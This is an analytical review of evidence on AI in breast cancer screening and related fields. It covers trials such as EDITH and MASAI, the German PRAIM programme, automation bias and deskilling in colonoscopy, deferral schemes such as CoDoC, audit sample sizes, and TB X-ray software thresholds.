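The AI flagged 14.6% of women in GEMINI, up from 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site in Aberdeen. Each extra percentage point adds 100 flags to review for every 10,000 women. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a similar problem at 12 UK sites, where researchers had to recalibrate the threshold of Google's system when they installed it without using it for patients' care.

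### The EDITH trial in the UK

The UK's EDITH trial will be much larger than any of these. The government announced it in February 2025, and recruitment began in Cambridge on 23 November 2026. NHS England expects nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites to take part over three years (*First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*).

EDITH has three randomised groups, one receiving standard double reading and two receiving AI-assisted screening. According to dpa-AFX's *NHS Launches Major Trial To Find If AI Can Diagnose Breast Cancer*, one expert will read the images with a low likelihood of cancer and two will read the others, so a human will read every examination. NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?* reports that the AI grades the images before human review in one AI group and examines them after human review in the other.

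Comparing the two AI groups could show whether readers do better when they form their own opinion first, which the small reader studies disagree on. If the researchers record that first opinion, they can also count the cancers that the AI misses but an independent reader catches. But women in England are screened every three years, so the count of interval cancers would not be complete until about 2032 if recruitment finishes on time.

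### Whether the results carry over to short-staffed services

Jessie Gommers, quoted by AJMC (2026), argues that MASAI's results potentially justify using AI to ease the pressure on radiologists. The services under the most pressure differ from the one in the trial. Fourteen of MASAI's 16 readers had more than five years' experience of reading screening mammograms, and only those with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read alone. All 16 worked at one unit in Sweden, which has 2.6 times as many radiologists per head as the UK. Lång and colleagues warn that the results may not apply where readers are less experienced.

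Some of the benefit should carry over, because the AI gives an image the same score however busy the hospital is. In the interim results, readers found 208 cancers among the AI-group examinations with a score of 10, while standard double reading found 203 in the entire control group, which was almost the same size as the AI group. Even if the single readers had missed all 36 cancers they found, slightly more cancers would have been detected in the AI group.

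The interval cancer result is less robust. Those 36 cancers amount to 0.9 per 1,000 women. If the single readers had missed them and half had then appeared as interval cancers, the AI group's interval cancer rate would have risen from 1.55 to about 2.0 per 1,000, above the control group's 1.76, and the trial would have failed to show non-inferiority. A service whose readers hurry through low-scoring examinations could therefore report a good detection rate while more of the women it screened developed interval cancers.

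Hurried readers could do even more harm on the high-scoring examinations. If they had missed a fifth of the 208 cancers there, that would have been about 42 cancers, more than the single readers found in all the other examinations. The trial's readers also had to reject most of the AI's high scores, since only one in 14 women with those scores had cancer. Recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have more than tripled the recall rate.

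AI may benefit less specialised readers in a different way. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a study in which general radiologists recalled 10.4% of women with AI and 9.06% without it. The share of recalled women who had cancer rose from 3.38% to 3.89%. These figures imply that the radiologists found about 4.0 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 3.1 without it. The additional recalls also created more follow-up work, which a short-staffed clinic may not have time to do.

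Some services cannot realistically offer double reading by rested experts. If a programme is months behind, every woman with cancer waits longer for her diagnosis, and AI-supported single reading could be safer than that delay even if its results were somewhat worse than MASAI's. None of these trials was designed to make that comparison. EDITH's 30 sites will probably differ in staffing, so its researchers could check whether results are worse where readers have less time. Records from routine use, such as those of the German PRAIM study, already cover a wider range of services.

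Readers may also change how they use AI over time. MASAI recruited for 20 months, and detection seemed to improve during the trial. Radiologists using AI found 20% more cancers than the control group in the interim analysis and 29% more in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to use the AI and perhaps trusting it more, though chance could explain the difference. Greater trust helps when the AI is right, but Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could itself lead readers to rely on the software too much. Many Swedish regions already use AI in screening, and Kristina Lång says it is rather easy to start, since a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing IT systems.

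## Records from screening programmes that use AI

Some screening programmes already use AI routinely, and their records cover a wider range of readers and machines than the trials do. The main example is PRAIM, in which Eisemann and colleagues followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For each examination, the 119 radiologists chose between their ordinary viewing software and an AI-supported viewer made by Vara, a German company.

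### The "normal" tag and the alert

Vara's software sorts examinations into three groups. The least suspicious 60% or so get the "normal" tag in the worklist, and the viewer has a tab that lists only these examinations so that radiologists can read them quickly one after another. The most suspicious 1.5% or so can trigger the "safety net" alert described earlier, which appears only if the radiologist has judged the examination unsuspicious. The remaining examinations, nearly 40%, get neither.

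Two radiologists still read each woman's images. Eisemann and colleagues counted an examination in the AI group if at least one of the radiologists reported it in the AI viewer. For 152,970 of the 260,739 women in this group (59%), one of the two radiologists worked without any AI result. The other 201,079 women formed the control group. The software scored their images too, but neither radiologist reported them in the AI viewer.

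### More cancers found, after a large correction

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

Before adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 against 6.0 in the control group, an increase of 8%, and 44.5 recalls per 1,000 against 38.4, an increase of 16%. The adjustment more than doubled the gain in detection and turned the rise in recalls into a slight fall.

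Eisemann and colleagues adjusted their comparison because radiologists' choice of software could bias it. In feedback sessions, they learned that some radiologists read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and then switched to their ordinary software for the rest, which gave the control group more than its share of suspicious examinations. The AI viewer at first lacked some useful functions, such as enlarging all four images together. Annotations also didn't transfer well between viewers, which was inconvenient at consensus conferences. Eisemann and colleagues call the resulting bias reading-behaviour bias. They show that if radiologists used the AI viewer for 66.8% of examinations tagged "normal" and 61.7% of the others, the measured detection rates would differ by 13.6% even if AI had no effect.

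To correct for the bias, the researchers estimated a propensity score *e* for each examination, which is the chance that its radiologists would use the AI viewer for an examination with that tag. They then used overlap weighting, which multiplies examinations in the AI group by 1 − *e* and those in the control group by *e*. Suppose two radiologists read 100 examinations with the same tag and use the AI viewer for 90 of them, so *e* is 0.9. The 90 count as 9 (90 × 0.1), and so do the other ten (10 × 0.9). After weighting, the two groups have the same mix of radiologists and tags.

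After discovering the bias, the researchers had to abandon their original analysis plan and choose this method. Changing the plan at that point is a weakness in any study, but they tested several methods on simulated data before choosing it, and they published their data and code. Adjusting for each radiologist separately gave a similar increase of 19.0%. But the weighting corrects only for who read the examination and how the software tagged it. If a radiologist opened a tagged examination in the AI viewer, noticed a lump and reported it in the other viewer to make the consensus conference easier, the cancer would count for the control group and the weighting would not correct the error.

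More than half of the additional cancers were in situ. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 in situ cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 without it. They found 5.2 invasive cancers per 1,000 with AI and 4.8 without, a difference that could be due to chance. They found slightly fewer invasive cancers of the fastest-growing grade with AI (0.6 against 0.8 per 1,000). Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that some of the extra in situ cancers might never have caused harm.

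### How radiologists responded to alerts

The software scored 3,959 examinations in the AI group high enough for an alert. Radiologists had judged 2,233 of these unsuspicious, so they saw an alert for each one. They accepted 1,077 alerts, or 48%. After consensus conferences, 541 of the women were recalled for tests, which found 204 cancers, 142 of them invasive.

About 9% of the alerts that the German radiologists saw led to a cancer diagnosis. In Aberdeen, where de Vries and colleagues used a much lower threshold, only 0.8% of the extra AI flags that senior readers reviewed led to one. This difference probably helps explain why the German radiologists were more willing to change their minds.

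Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would have been missed without the alerts. This may be an overstatement, since the second radiologist might have flagged some of these women anyway. If the claim is roughly right, the alerts added about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women, which would account for most of the adjusted gain of 1.0 per 1,000.

Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and some of the women whose scans triggered them may have had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues planned to find out through two to three years of follow-up, which would also show what happened to the 536 women who were not recalled even though a radiologist had accepted the alert.

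### How radiologists reviewed examinations tagged "normal"

Radiologists took a median of 16 seconds to read an examination tagged "normal", 30 seconds for one with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds for one in the alert group. Images without anything suspicious are quicker to read anyway, so the tag may not have made radiologists hurry. The researchers could not time readings in the ordinary viewers, so they do not know how long radiologists would have taken to read the same images without the tag.

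The published counts allow a comparison of what radiologists found. The percentages and rates in this table are calculated directly from those counts and are not adjusted for who read the images.

| | Tagged "normal": AI group | Tagged "normal": control group | Not tagged: AI group | Not tagged: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 154,891 | 107,164 | 105,848 | 93,915 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% | 23.0% | 17.6% |
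| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 | 1,659 | 1,177 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 0.13 | 0.23 | 15.7 | 12.5 |

Among examinations that the software considered normal, the AI group found a little over half as many cancers per 1,000 as the control group, whose radiologists reported without the AI viewer. The AI group found 20 cancers in these examinations and would have found about 36 at the control group's rate. This difference would be expected if the "normal" tag made radiologists less careful.

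Chance is another possible explanation. The numbers are small, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.31 to 1.00, so chance could just about account for the gap. Radiologists also chose which examinations to read with AI, and some may have moved worrying ones to the other viewer. In most of the AI group, only one of the two readers used the AI viewer, which should have weakened any effect of the tag.

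The consensus conference figures are ambiguous evidence of whether the tag reassured radiologists. The AI group sent almost exactly the same share of tagged examinations to a conference as the control group (5.2% and 5.1%), although it should have sent fewer if the tag had simply reassured them. However, the AI group sent far more of the untagged examinations (23.0% against 17.6%), and accepted alerts explain only about one percentage point of that difference. The radiologists who used AI most may therefore have been more cautious in general, and the tag may have made them less so. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may "exploit automation bias" to reduce unnecessary recalls, but the same bias could make a radiologist dismiss a real cancer.

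Reviewing these examinations took a great deal of work for each cancer found. The mean reading time was 39 seconds, well above the median because some readings took much longer. At that mean, reading all 154,891 examinations once takes about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours for each of the 20 cancers. Double reading would take twice as long if the second radiologist worked at the same speed. The examinations also led to 8,032 consensus conferences and 1,905 recalls, so about 94 healthy women were recalled for each cancer. By contrast, reading all 3,959 examinations in the alert group once would take about 109 hours at the median time of 99 seconds, or roughly half an hour for each of the 204 cancers that followed an accepted alert. Using the mean would raise that figure, but almost certainly not to anywhere near 84 hours.

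Eisemann and colleagues modelled what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. Detection in the AI group would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower. This is a reasonable argument for spending less time on such examinations. But the model counts only the cancers that radiologists found, so if they searched the tagged images less carefully than they could have, it underestimates the benefit of a careful reading.

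Calculating the catch rate for these AI misses requires knowing how many cancers both the software and the radiologists overlooked. If 20 more women with "normal" tags later developed an interval cancer that was visible on the original images, the radiologists caught half of the visible cancers and would be a fairly good safeguard. If there were 180 such women, the radiologists caught a tenth, and their 1,680 hours of work would provide a poor safeguard.

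### The developer's part in PRAIM

Vara paid for PRAIM and helped design it, interpret the data and write the paper. According to Eisemann and colleagues, three of the authors were Vara employees with stock options, and five others were radiologists who took part in the study as Vara's customers. Two researchers at the University of Lübeck did the statistical analysis, which Vara's staff reviewed.

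These interests matter more than usual because the main result depends heavily on an adjustment that the team chose late. Independent statisticians can check it using the public data. Vara updated the AI models three times during the study, so the results cover several versions of the software, as they would in ordinary use.

### Before and after AI in Copenhagen's region

The Capital Region of Denmark introduced AI for all its screening on 18 November 2021, so radiologists could not choose which women's examinations to read with it. Before the change, two radiologists read every examination. Afterwards, one senior breast radiologist read each examination with a low AI score, and two radiologists read each of the others with AI support. In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues compared roughly a year of screening before the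 change with roughly a year after it.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 60,751 | 58,246 |
| Recall rate | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1,452 | 950 |
| Cancers found | 423 | 480 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Median time since previous screen | 845 days | 993 days |

The last row is a serious problem for the comparison. Women in the AI period had waited about five months longer since their previous mammogram, so more of them would have developed a detectable cancer. Detection rose by 18% and the interval between mammograms by 17.5%. If the number of detectable cancers grew in proportion to that interval, the longer wait alone could explain nearly all of the increase in detection.

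The AI probably did contribute, because the share of invasive cancers no larger than a centimetre rose from 36.6% to 44.9%. A longer wait should have lowered that share by giving tumours more time to grow. A longer wait also seems unlikely to have cut unnecessary recalls by a third. Part of that fall may have come from having one reader instead of two for most women, which left fewer chances for someone to raise a concern. A single reader could also have missed cancers that a second would have caught.

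Lauritzen and colleagues followed the women for at least 180 days, which is long enough to confirm most cancers found at screening but much too short to count the interval cancers. At first, only one radiologist read examinations with scores up to 5. Less than six months later, the region raised that limit to 7, before anyone could tell from interval cancers whether the original limit was safe.

The change reduced the number of readings by 33.5%. About two-thirds of women had one reader, and removing that reader as well would have doubled the reduction to 67%. Vejborg (2026) reports in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* that the region prepared for the change by running two simulations on the records of 114,421 women. The software's founder took part in the simulations.

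The Danish radiologists, like MASAI's readers, were experienced specialists, so a service without such staff might get worse results with the same rule. In RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*, Lauritzen and his team caution that results depend on the reading rules, the radiologists and how they interact with the software.

Recalls fell by 20% in Denmark, rose by 13% in a Spanish programme and barely changed in PRAIM, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review. The review suggests that the threshold and the procedure for settling disagreements determine the effect on recalls, regardless of the software. This is plausible, but the programmes also differed in their readers and patients, so comparing them can't show what caused the different results.

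A programme can also use AI without removing any human reading. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes the use of AI in Hungary as an extra reader after ordinary double reading, first at one centre, then at several, and finally in full routine use. The AI flagged cases for a further human review, which found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women. Several of the researchers worked for the software's developer, Kheiron. Like the design in Aberdeen, this adds to the radiologists' work, which a short-staffed service may be unable to take on.

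### Older detection software in the United States

American radiology practices began buying computer-aided detection software in the late 1990s, long before the current generation of AI. The software marked possible cancers on mammograms for the radiologist to check. Early studies suggested that it would help radiologists find cancers they had overlooked, and it became a standard part of American screening.

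Records from routine screening show no clear benefit from computer-aided detection software. In *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (2007), Fenton and colleagues found that radiologists recalled more healthy women and ordered more biopsies after their facilities introduced the software, without a clear increase in the number of cancers found. Lehman and colleagues repeated the comparison with digital mammograms in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015) and found no improvement in accuracy. Radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without detected, if anything, a smaller share of cancers when they used it.

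Those results don't carry over directly to current products. The older software often marked harmless tissue, so radiologists had to dismiss many false marks for each useful one. In PRAIM, radiologists saw an alert on fewer than 1% of examinations, and 38% of the women recalled after a radiologist accepted an alert had cancer. The German and Danish programmes also found more cancers, while the American facilities did not. The American experience is still a good reason to keep measuring results after a product becomes standard, because the lack of the expected benefit became clear only after years of routine use.

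### Colonoscopy without AI after regular use of it

Regular use of AI might also make clinicians worse at finding disease without it. This loss of skill, often called deskilling, would lead them to catch fewer of the cases AI misses, since they have to find those unaided. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the procedure.

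Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the software.

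Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. Among the most dangerous findings, the average number of advanced adenomas per patient stayed the same, and doctors found six cancers before the change and eight after it, though these numbers are too small to rule out a loss.

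The mix of patients changed at the same time as the software. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres gave the freed appointments to patients on their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. If the waiting-list patients had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age and sex, the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors were as careful as before. This is hard to check because the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

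Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that the heavier workload could have tired or rushed the doctors. The near-doubling makes this explanation look stronger than it is, because the new patients took appointments that would otherwise have gone to screening patients, whom the study did not count. The doctors' total workload may have changed much less.

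The results with AI switched on are a further reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors with AI assistance found an adenoma in 25.3% of 734 patients, below the 28.4% they had found earlier without it. Over-reliance could explain this if doctors searched less whether or not AI was on, and the software made up only part of the loss. But a change in the patients would also lower both rates, without any change in the doctors' skill.

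One centre also contributed heavily to the fall. Its rate dropped from 39.7% to 27.6%, while the combined rate at the other three, calculated from the published counts, fell from 24.7% to 20.2%. Given the number of patients, the 4.5-point drop at those three could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually high starting rate may have returned towards normal.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. A reminder might be enough to get doctors searching properly again if they have only got used to waiting for the software's marks, but doctors who have lost the skill would need retraining.

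In a reply with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may sensibly shift their attention when software takes over part of a task, for example by watching each frame less closely and taking more care to expose the whole bowel lining. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is off or wrong. The Polish figures don't show a benefit from any such shift, since detection with AI was no higher than before. Replying to the published letters, Budzyń and colleagues said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that better trials should establish whether the effect is real.

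For a time, this was almost the only direct evidence. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for studies of deskilling from medical AI and found no other. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), later had a more reassuring result. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

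| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group performed significantly better or worse after AI was withdrawn than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after withdrawal were 0.93 times the odds before AI (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The corresponding ratio in the Polish study was 0.69, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway, although a smaller one remains possible.

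The two studies may be compatible. When researchers measured their unaided performance, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the software. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real effect, because it did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. For the less experienced doctors, nearly a year and a half passed between the first and last phases, so ordinary learning may have hidden some loss of skill.

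If the loss occurs mainly while clinicians switch between working with and without AI, it could also affect studies of mammography. Most radiologists in PRAIM read for both groups, as did those in MASAI. If using AI made them less thorough when they read without it, they would have found fewer cancers in the control group, and AI would have looked more beneficial than it was. Budzyń and colleagues raise the same concern about earlier trials of AI in colonoscopy. Comparing each radiologist's detection rate in the control group with their rate before AI was introduced would help test for this effect.

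## Ways to organise review when reviewers are scarce

A service with too few readers has to decide which cases most need one. MASAI sent only the examinations with the highest AI scores to a second reader. Selective deferral instead sends clinicians the cases where they are more likely than the AI to be right.

### Sending readers the uncertain cases

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) described CoDoC, an early system of this kind developed mainly at Google and DeepMind. It was published in a journal in 2023. CoDoC uses only the score from an existing diagnostic AI. If the score falls within certain ranges, clinicians read the case in their usual way without AI. Otherwise the AI decides alone.

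To find those ranges, the researchers need past cases for which they know the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. For examinations that the AI would pass as normal, deferring is worthwhile if:

λ × *G* > (1 − λ) × *L*

*G* is the sensitivity gained from cancers that clinicians would catch at that score, and *L* is the specificity lost because they would also recall some healthy women. The weight given to sensitivity is λ, which is between 0 and 1.

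In the earlier example of 10,000 women, the AI passed 9,415, ten of whom had cancer. Suppose 1,000 of these women scored just below the threshold, and six of the ten cancers were among them. If readers would find three of the six and recall 40 healthy women, deferring this group to them raises sensitivity by 3 percentage points (3 of 100 cancers) and lowers specificity by 0.4 points (40 of 9,900 healthy women). Among the other 8,415, readers might find one of the four cancers but recall 250 healthy women, which would raise sensitivity by 1 point and lower specificity by 2.5. If sensitivity and specificity are weighted equally, CoDoC would defer the first group to readers and leave the second to the AI. Readers would then look at about a ninth of the examinations that the AI had passed, and would catch 30% of the cancers it missed, compared with 40% if they read them all.

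The rule does not account for readers' time. A short-staffed service could do so by deferring cases to a reader only when the gain exceeded the loss by some margin.

It is hard to estimate what clinicians would catch at each score because the past data contain few cancers. For one American dataset, the researchers had only 26 to learn from. With so few, many cut-offs fit the past cases equally well but may fail on new ones. CoDoC therefore smooths the data, so that each estimate draws on cases with similar scores.

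The researchers tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 women at two English centres, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed within 39 months.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

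Deferring to double reading did at least as well as double reading every examination, and used a third of the readings. CoDoC with a single reader had higher specificity than double reading, but its sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, so it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. The researchers' claim that it was more accurate than double reading is therefore true only of specificity. Another setting of the single-reader version found more cancers (72.6%) but recalled about twice as many healthy women as double reading.

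These results come from a simulation that reused the readers' original decisions. This assumes the readers would have decided the same way on a much shorter list. The AI is also several years old, and clinicians might add less to a better one.

CoDoC uses the AI's score to estimate how reliable the AI's answer is. Sarah Verboom, a researcher at Radboud University Medical Center, points out that neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the score can be misleading. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes how her team added a separate estimate of uncertainty. The best measure was the entropy of the AI's prediction for the most suspicious region. Entropy is low when the estimated probability is near 0% or 100% and highest near 50%.

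The team set the thresholds on half of 41,469 Dutch screening examinations and tested them on the other half. The AI classed about 38% of examinations as certain and would have decided those alone, while two radiologists would have read the rest. This would have lowered recalls from 23.9 to 23.6 per 1,000 and cancers found from 6.7 to 6.6. On the examinations classed as certain, the AI's sensitivity was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for double reading.

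Only one cancer that radiologists had found at screening would have been missed, an in situ cancer that appeared as calcifications in a 52-year-old woman. The first radiologist had also passed it as normal, and the woman was recalled only because the second disagreed. A single human reviewer might therefore have missed it too.

The remaining examinations would be harder to read, because the AI had removed obvious cancers along with obviously healthy women. For the same reason, cancer was about as common in the uncertain examinations as in the certain ones (8.6 and 9.8 per 1,000), so readers would still be searching for something rare. If each remaining examination took 30% longer than the old average, the method would save about 20% of reading time instead of 38%. According to AJMC, the researchers want further work, ideally a prospective trial, to measure the actual saving.

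Under this scheme, the AI alone would also make 19% of the recalls. AJMC reports a more cautious version, in which the AI decides alone only when it rates the probability of cancer as low with high certainty. Radiologists could then stop its false alarms, but they still could not catch the cancers it missed in the cases it decided alone.

Simulations in other fields show larger reductions in workload. *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians* reports 93% less work for clinicians and 11% fewer false positives on lung cancer scans, with no loss of sensitivity. *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* tested a strategy for liver cancer in which radiologists concentrated on the AI's negative results, examining images where one model had found no lesion and reviewing cases that a second model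 would not have recalled. This cut their workload by 54.5% with non-inferior sensitivity. The strategy is a good way to catch cancers the AI misses, but it would save little time in mammography, where the AI clears well over 80% of women.

A service can also have a human read every patient's images but shorten some of the readings. *Workload reduction of digital breast tomosynthesis screening using artificial intelligence* simulated this approach, with radiologists reading all the tomosynthesis slices for high-risk women and only a flat summary image for the others. The researchers had no readings of the summary images, so they substituted readings of ordinary mammograms.

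### Protecting the reader's judgement

Readers who assess a case before seeing the AI result should, in principle, catch as many of the AI's misses as they would unaided. The evidence described earlier is mixed. This order helped Kunar's students but made little difference to Pesapane's six radiologists, who still abandoned many correct opinions.

A safety-net alert like the one in PRAIM would deal with part of that problem, provided that the reader saw no other AI result. If the reader wants to recall a woman whom the AI has passed, no alert appears, so the AI's result cannot change the reader's mind. In the earlier programme of 100,000 women, the AI would flag about 5,450. Even if every flag led to a second look of 20 seconds, this would add only 30 hours to the 833 hours of first readings. The main drawback is that the reader must still do a full first reading, so the design saves no time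 unless it replaces another reader.

Changes to the display take almost no reader time. Nina Kottler, the radiologist quoted earlier, wants tools to show a confidence level for each answer instead of a plain yes or no, according to Knowable Magazine. A confidence score could help a reader dismiss a weak flag, as it may have done in the Nottingham study, but a wrong "normal" with a high score could be worse than one with no score. Heatmaps may also help, as they seemed to in Pesapane's experiment. Training matters too. In a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association, more than a quarter of physicians had received no training about AI, and only 11% had received a lot.

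Kottler also suggests tracking how often each radiologist agrees with the AI. She would talk to anyone who accepts 99 of 100 results from a tool that is right 95% of the time. This takes little effort and could identify a reader who accepts nearly every false alarm, but it shows almost nothing about whether readers catch the cancers that the AI misses in screening. In the programme of 100,000 women, the AI misses 120 cancers, so a reader who caught all of them would disagree with it on only 120 more examinations, or 0.12% of the total, than a reader who caught none.

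A more direct test is to insert known errors into the worklist. Airports similarly add pictures of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. A screening service could show readers old mammograms on which the AI missed a visible cancer, along with the low scores the AI gave them, and count how many the readers catch. Evans and colleagues' experiment with hidden test cases showed that this is practical. There appears to be no trial of whether such tests make clinicians better at reviewing AI.

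Inserting about 96 test cases with cancer would be enough to estimate a catch rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1²). Twenty readers could share them, at about five each per year, which would take each reader only a few minutes but would measure only the service as a whole. To assess one reader with the same precision, a manager would have to give that reader all 96, on top of the 30 or so real cancers in a year's 5,000 cases. Cancer would then be about four times as common on that reader's list, which might increase the attention the test was meant to measure. Someone also has to withdraw each test case before it reaches arbitration or produces a letter.

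### How large an audit has to be

A service can instead have a second radiologist re-read a random sample of the examinations that the AI and the first reader both passed. The difficulty is that so few of them contain a cancer. To estimate a miss rate *q* to within a fraction *r* of its true value, with 95% confidence, the sample needs roughly:

*n* = (1.96 / *r*)² / *q*

The table assumes that 0.5 per 1,000 passed examinations contain a visible cancer, except in the first and last rows. The hours are based on 30 seconds per examination.

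| Aim of the audit | Examinations to re-read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is below 1 per 1,000, by finding no cancers | 3,000 | 25 hours |
| Estimate the rate to within 50% | 31,000 | 260 hours |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 192,000 | 1,600 hours |
| Notice that the catch rate has fallen from 71% to 39% | 59,000 before and 59,000 after | 490 hours each time |

The first row uses the "rule of three", under which the true rate is probably below 3/*n* if a sample of *n* contains no cancers. Even a good service would often fail this test, because at a true rate of 0.35 per 1,000, a sample of 3,000 would contain at least one missed cancer about two times in three.

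The last row uses the two catch rates from the earlier worked example, which left 35 and 73 cancers undetected per 100,000 women. The sample sizes give an 80% chance of detecting the change. Few services that are short of readers could audit samples this large. The figures also assume that the auditor sees every visible cancer. An auditor who sees half of them would halve the measured rate.

An audit can review fewer examinations if it samples those with the highest AI scores. If the highest-scoring tenth of passed examinations contains half of the missed cancers, the rate of missed cancers in that tenth is 2.5 per 1,000, and reviewing 6,100 examinations from it is enough to estimate that rate to within 50%. However, the service would learn nothing about the other nine-tenths, where readers are most likely to hurry.

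Reviewing interval cancers takes far less time than either kind of audit. At the rate in MASAI's control group, 100,000 women would have about 176 interval cancers within two years. Reviewers could look at the earlier images for each of these cancers, check the AI score and record whether the cancer was visible. At five minutes per case, this would take about 15 hours, but the results would come years after the readings.

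### Systems that act without a reader

Tuberculosis (TB) screening has gone furthest in removing human readers. Since 2021, WHO has advised that software may replace them in reading digital chest X-rays when programmes screen people aged 15 and over for TB or decide who needs further tests. The recommendation is conditional and rests on low-certainty evidence. WHO kept it in a later guideline (WHO, 2025) and approved six software products in June 2025 (EATG, *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB*, 2025).

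WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains that many places have nobody trained to read X-rays, and that readers often disagree with each other and with themselves. In the evaluations WHO's experts considered, the accuracy of three software products overlapped substantially with that of human readers. The experts added that those readers may have been more skilled than the general practitioners who often read X-rays. The software's main drawback was that it could not detect lung diseases other than TB.

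The remaining safeguard is a laboratory test. People the software flags give a sputum sample, and staff should confirm TB before starting treatment. This corrects most false alarms without a radiologist. But people the software misses are not tested, so the choice of threshold matters a great deal.

Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, measured those misses in South African communities. They ran one widely used product on X-rays from 501 people with TB and 938 without, then modelled a programme that screened 10,000 people, 100 of them with TB, and gave a sputum test called Xpert to everyone the software flagged.

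| Software threshold | TB cases missed by the software (of 501) | People without TB flagged (of 938) | Cases found per 10,000 screened | Cost per case found and treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (set by the maker) | 190 | 97 | 40 | $2,207 |
| 24 | 119 | 276 | 50 | $2,940 |
| 5 | 48 | 517 | 59 | $3,745 |
| No software, Xpert for everyone | – | – | 65 | $4,698 |

At the maker's threshold, the software missed 38% of people with TB. At a threshold of 5, it missed about 10% but flagged more than half of the people without the disease. Expert readers who counted any abnormality as suspicious missed 72 of the 501 people with TB and flagged 471 of the 938 without it. By the same calculation, their readings would have led to about 56 cases being found per 10,000, slightly fewer than the software at its lowest threshold.

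A TB programme can reduce AI misses by lowering the AI's threshold and paying for more sputum tests, but a breast screening programme that lowered its threshold would need radiologists to deal with the extra flags.

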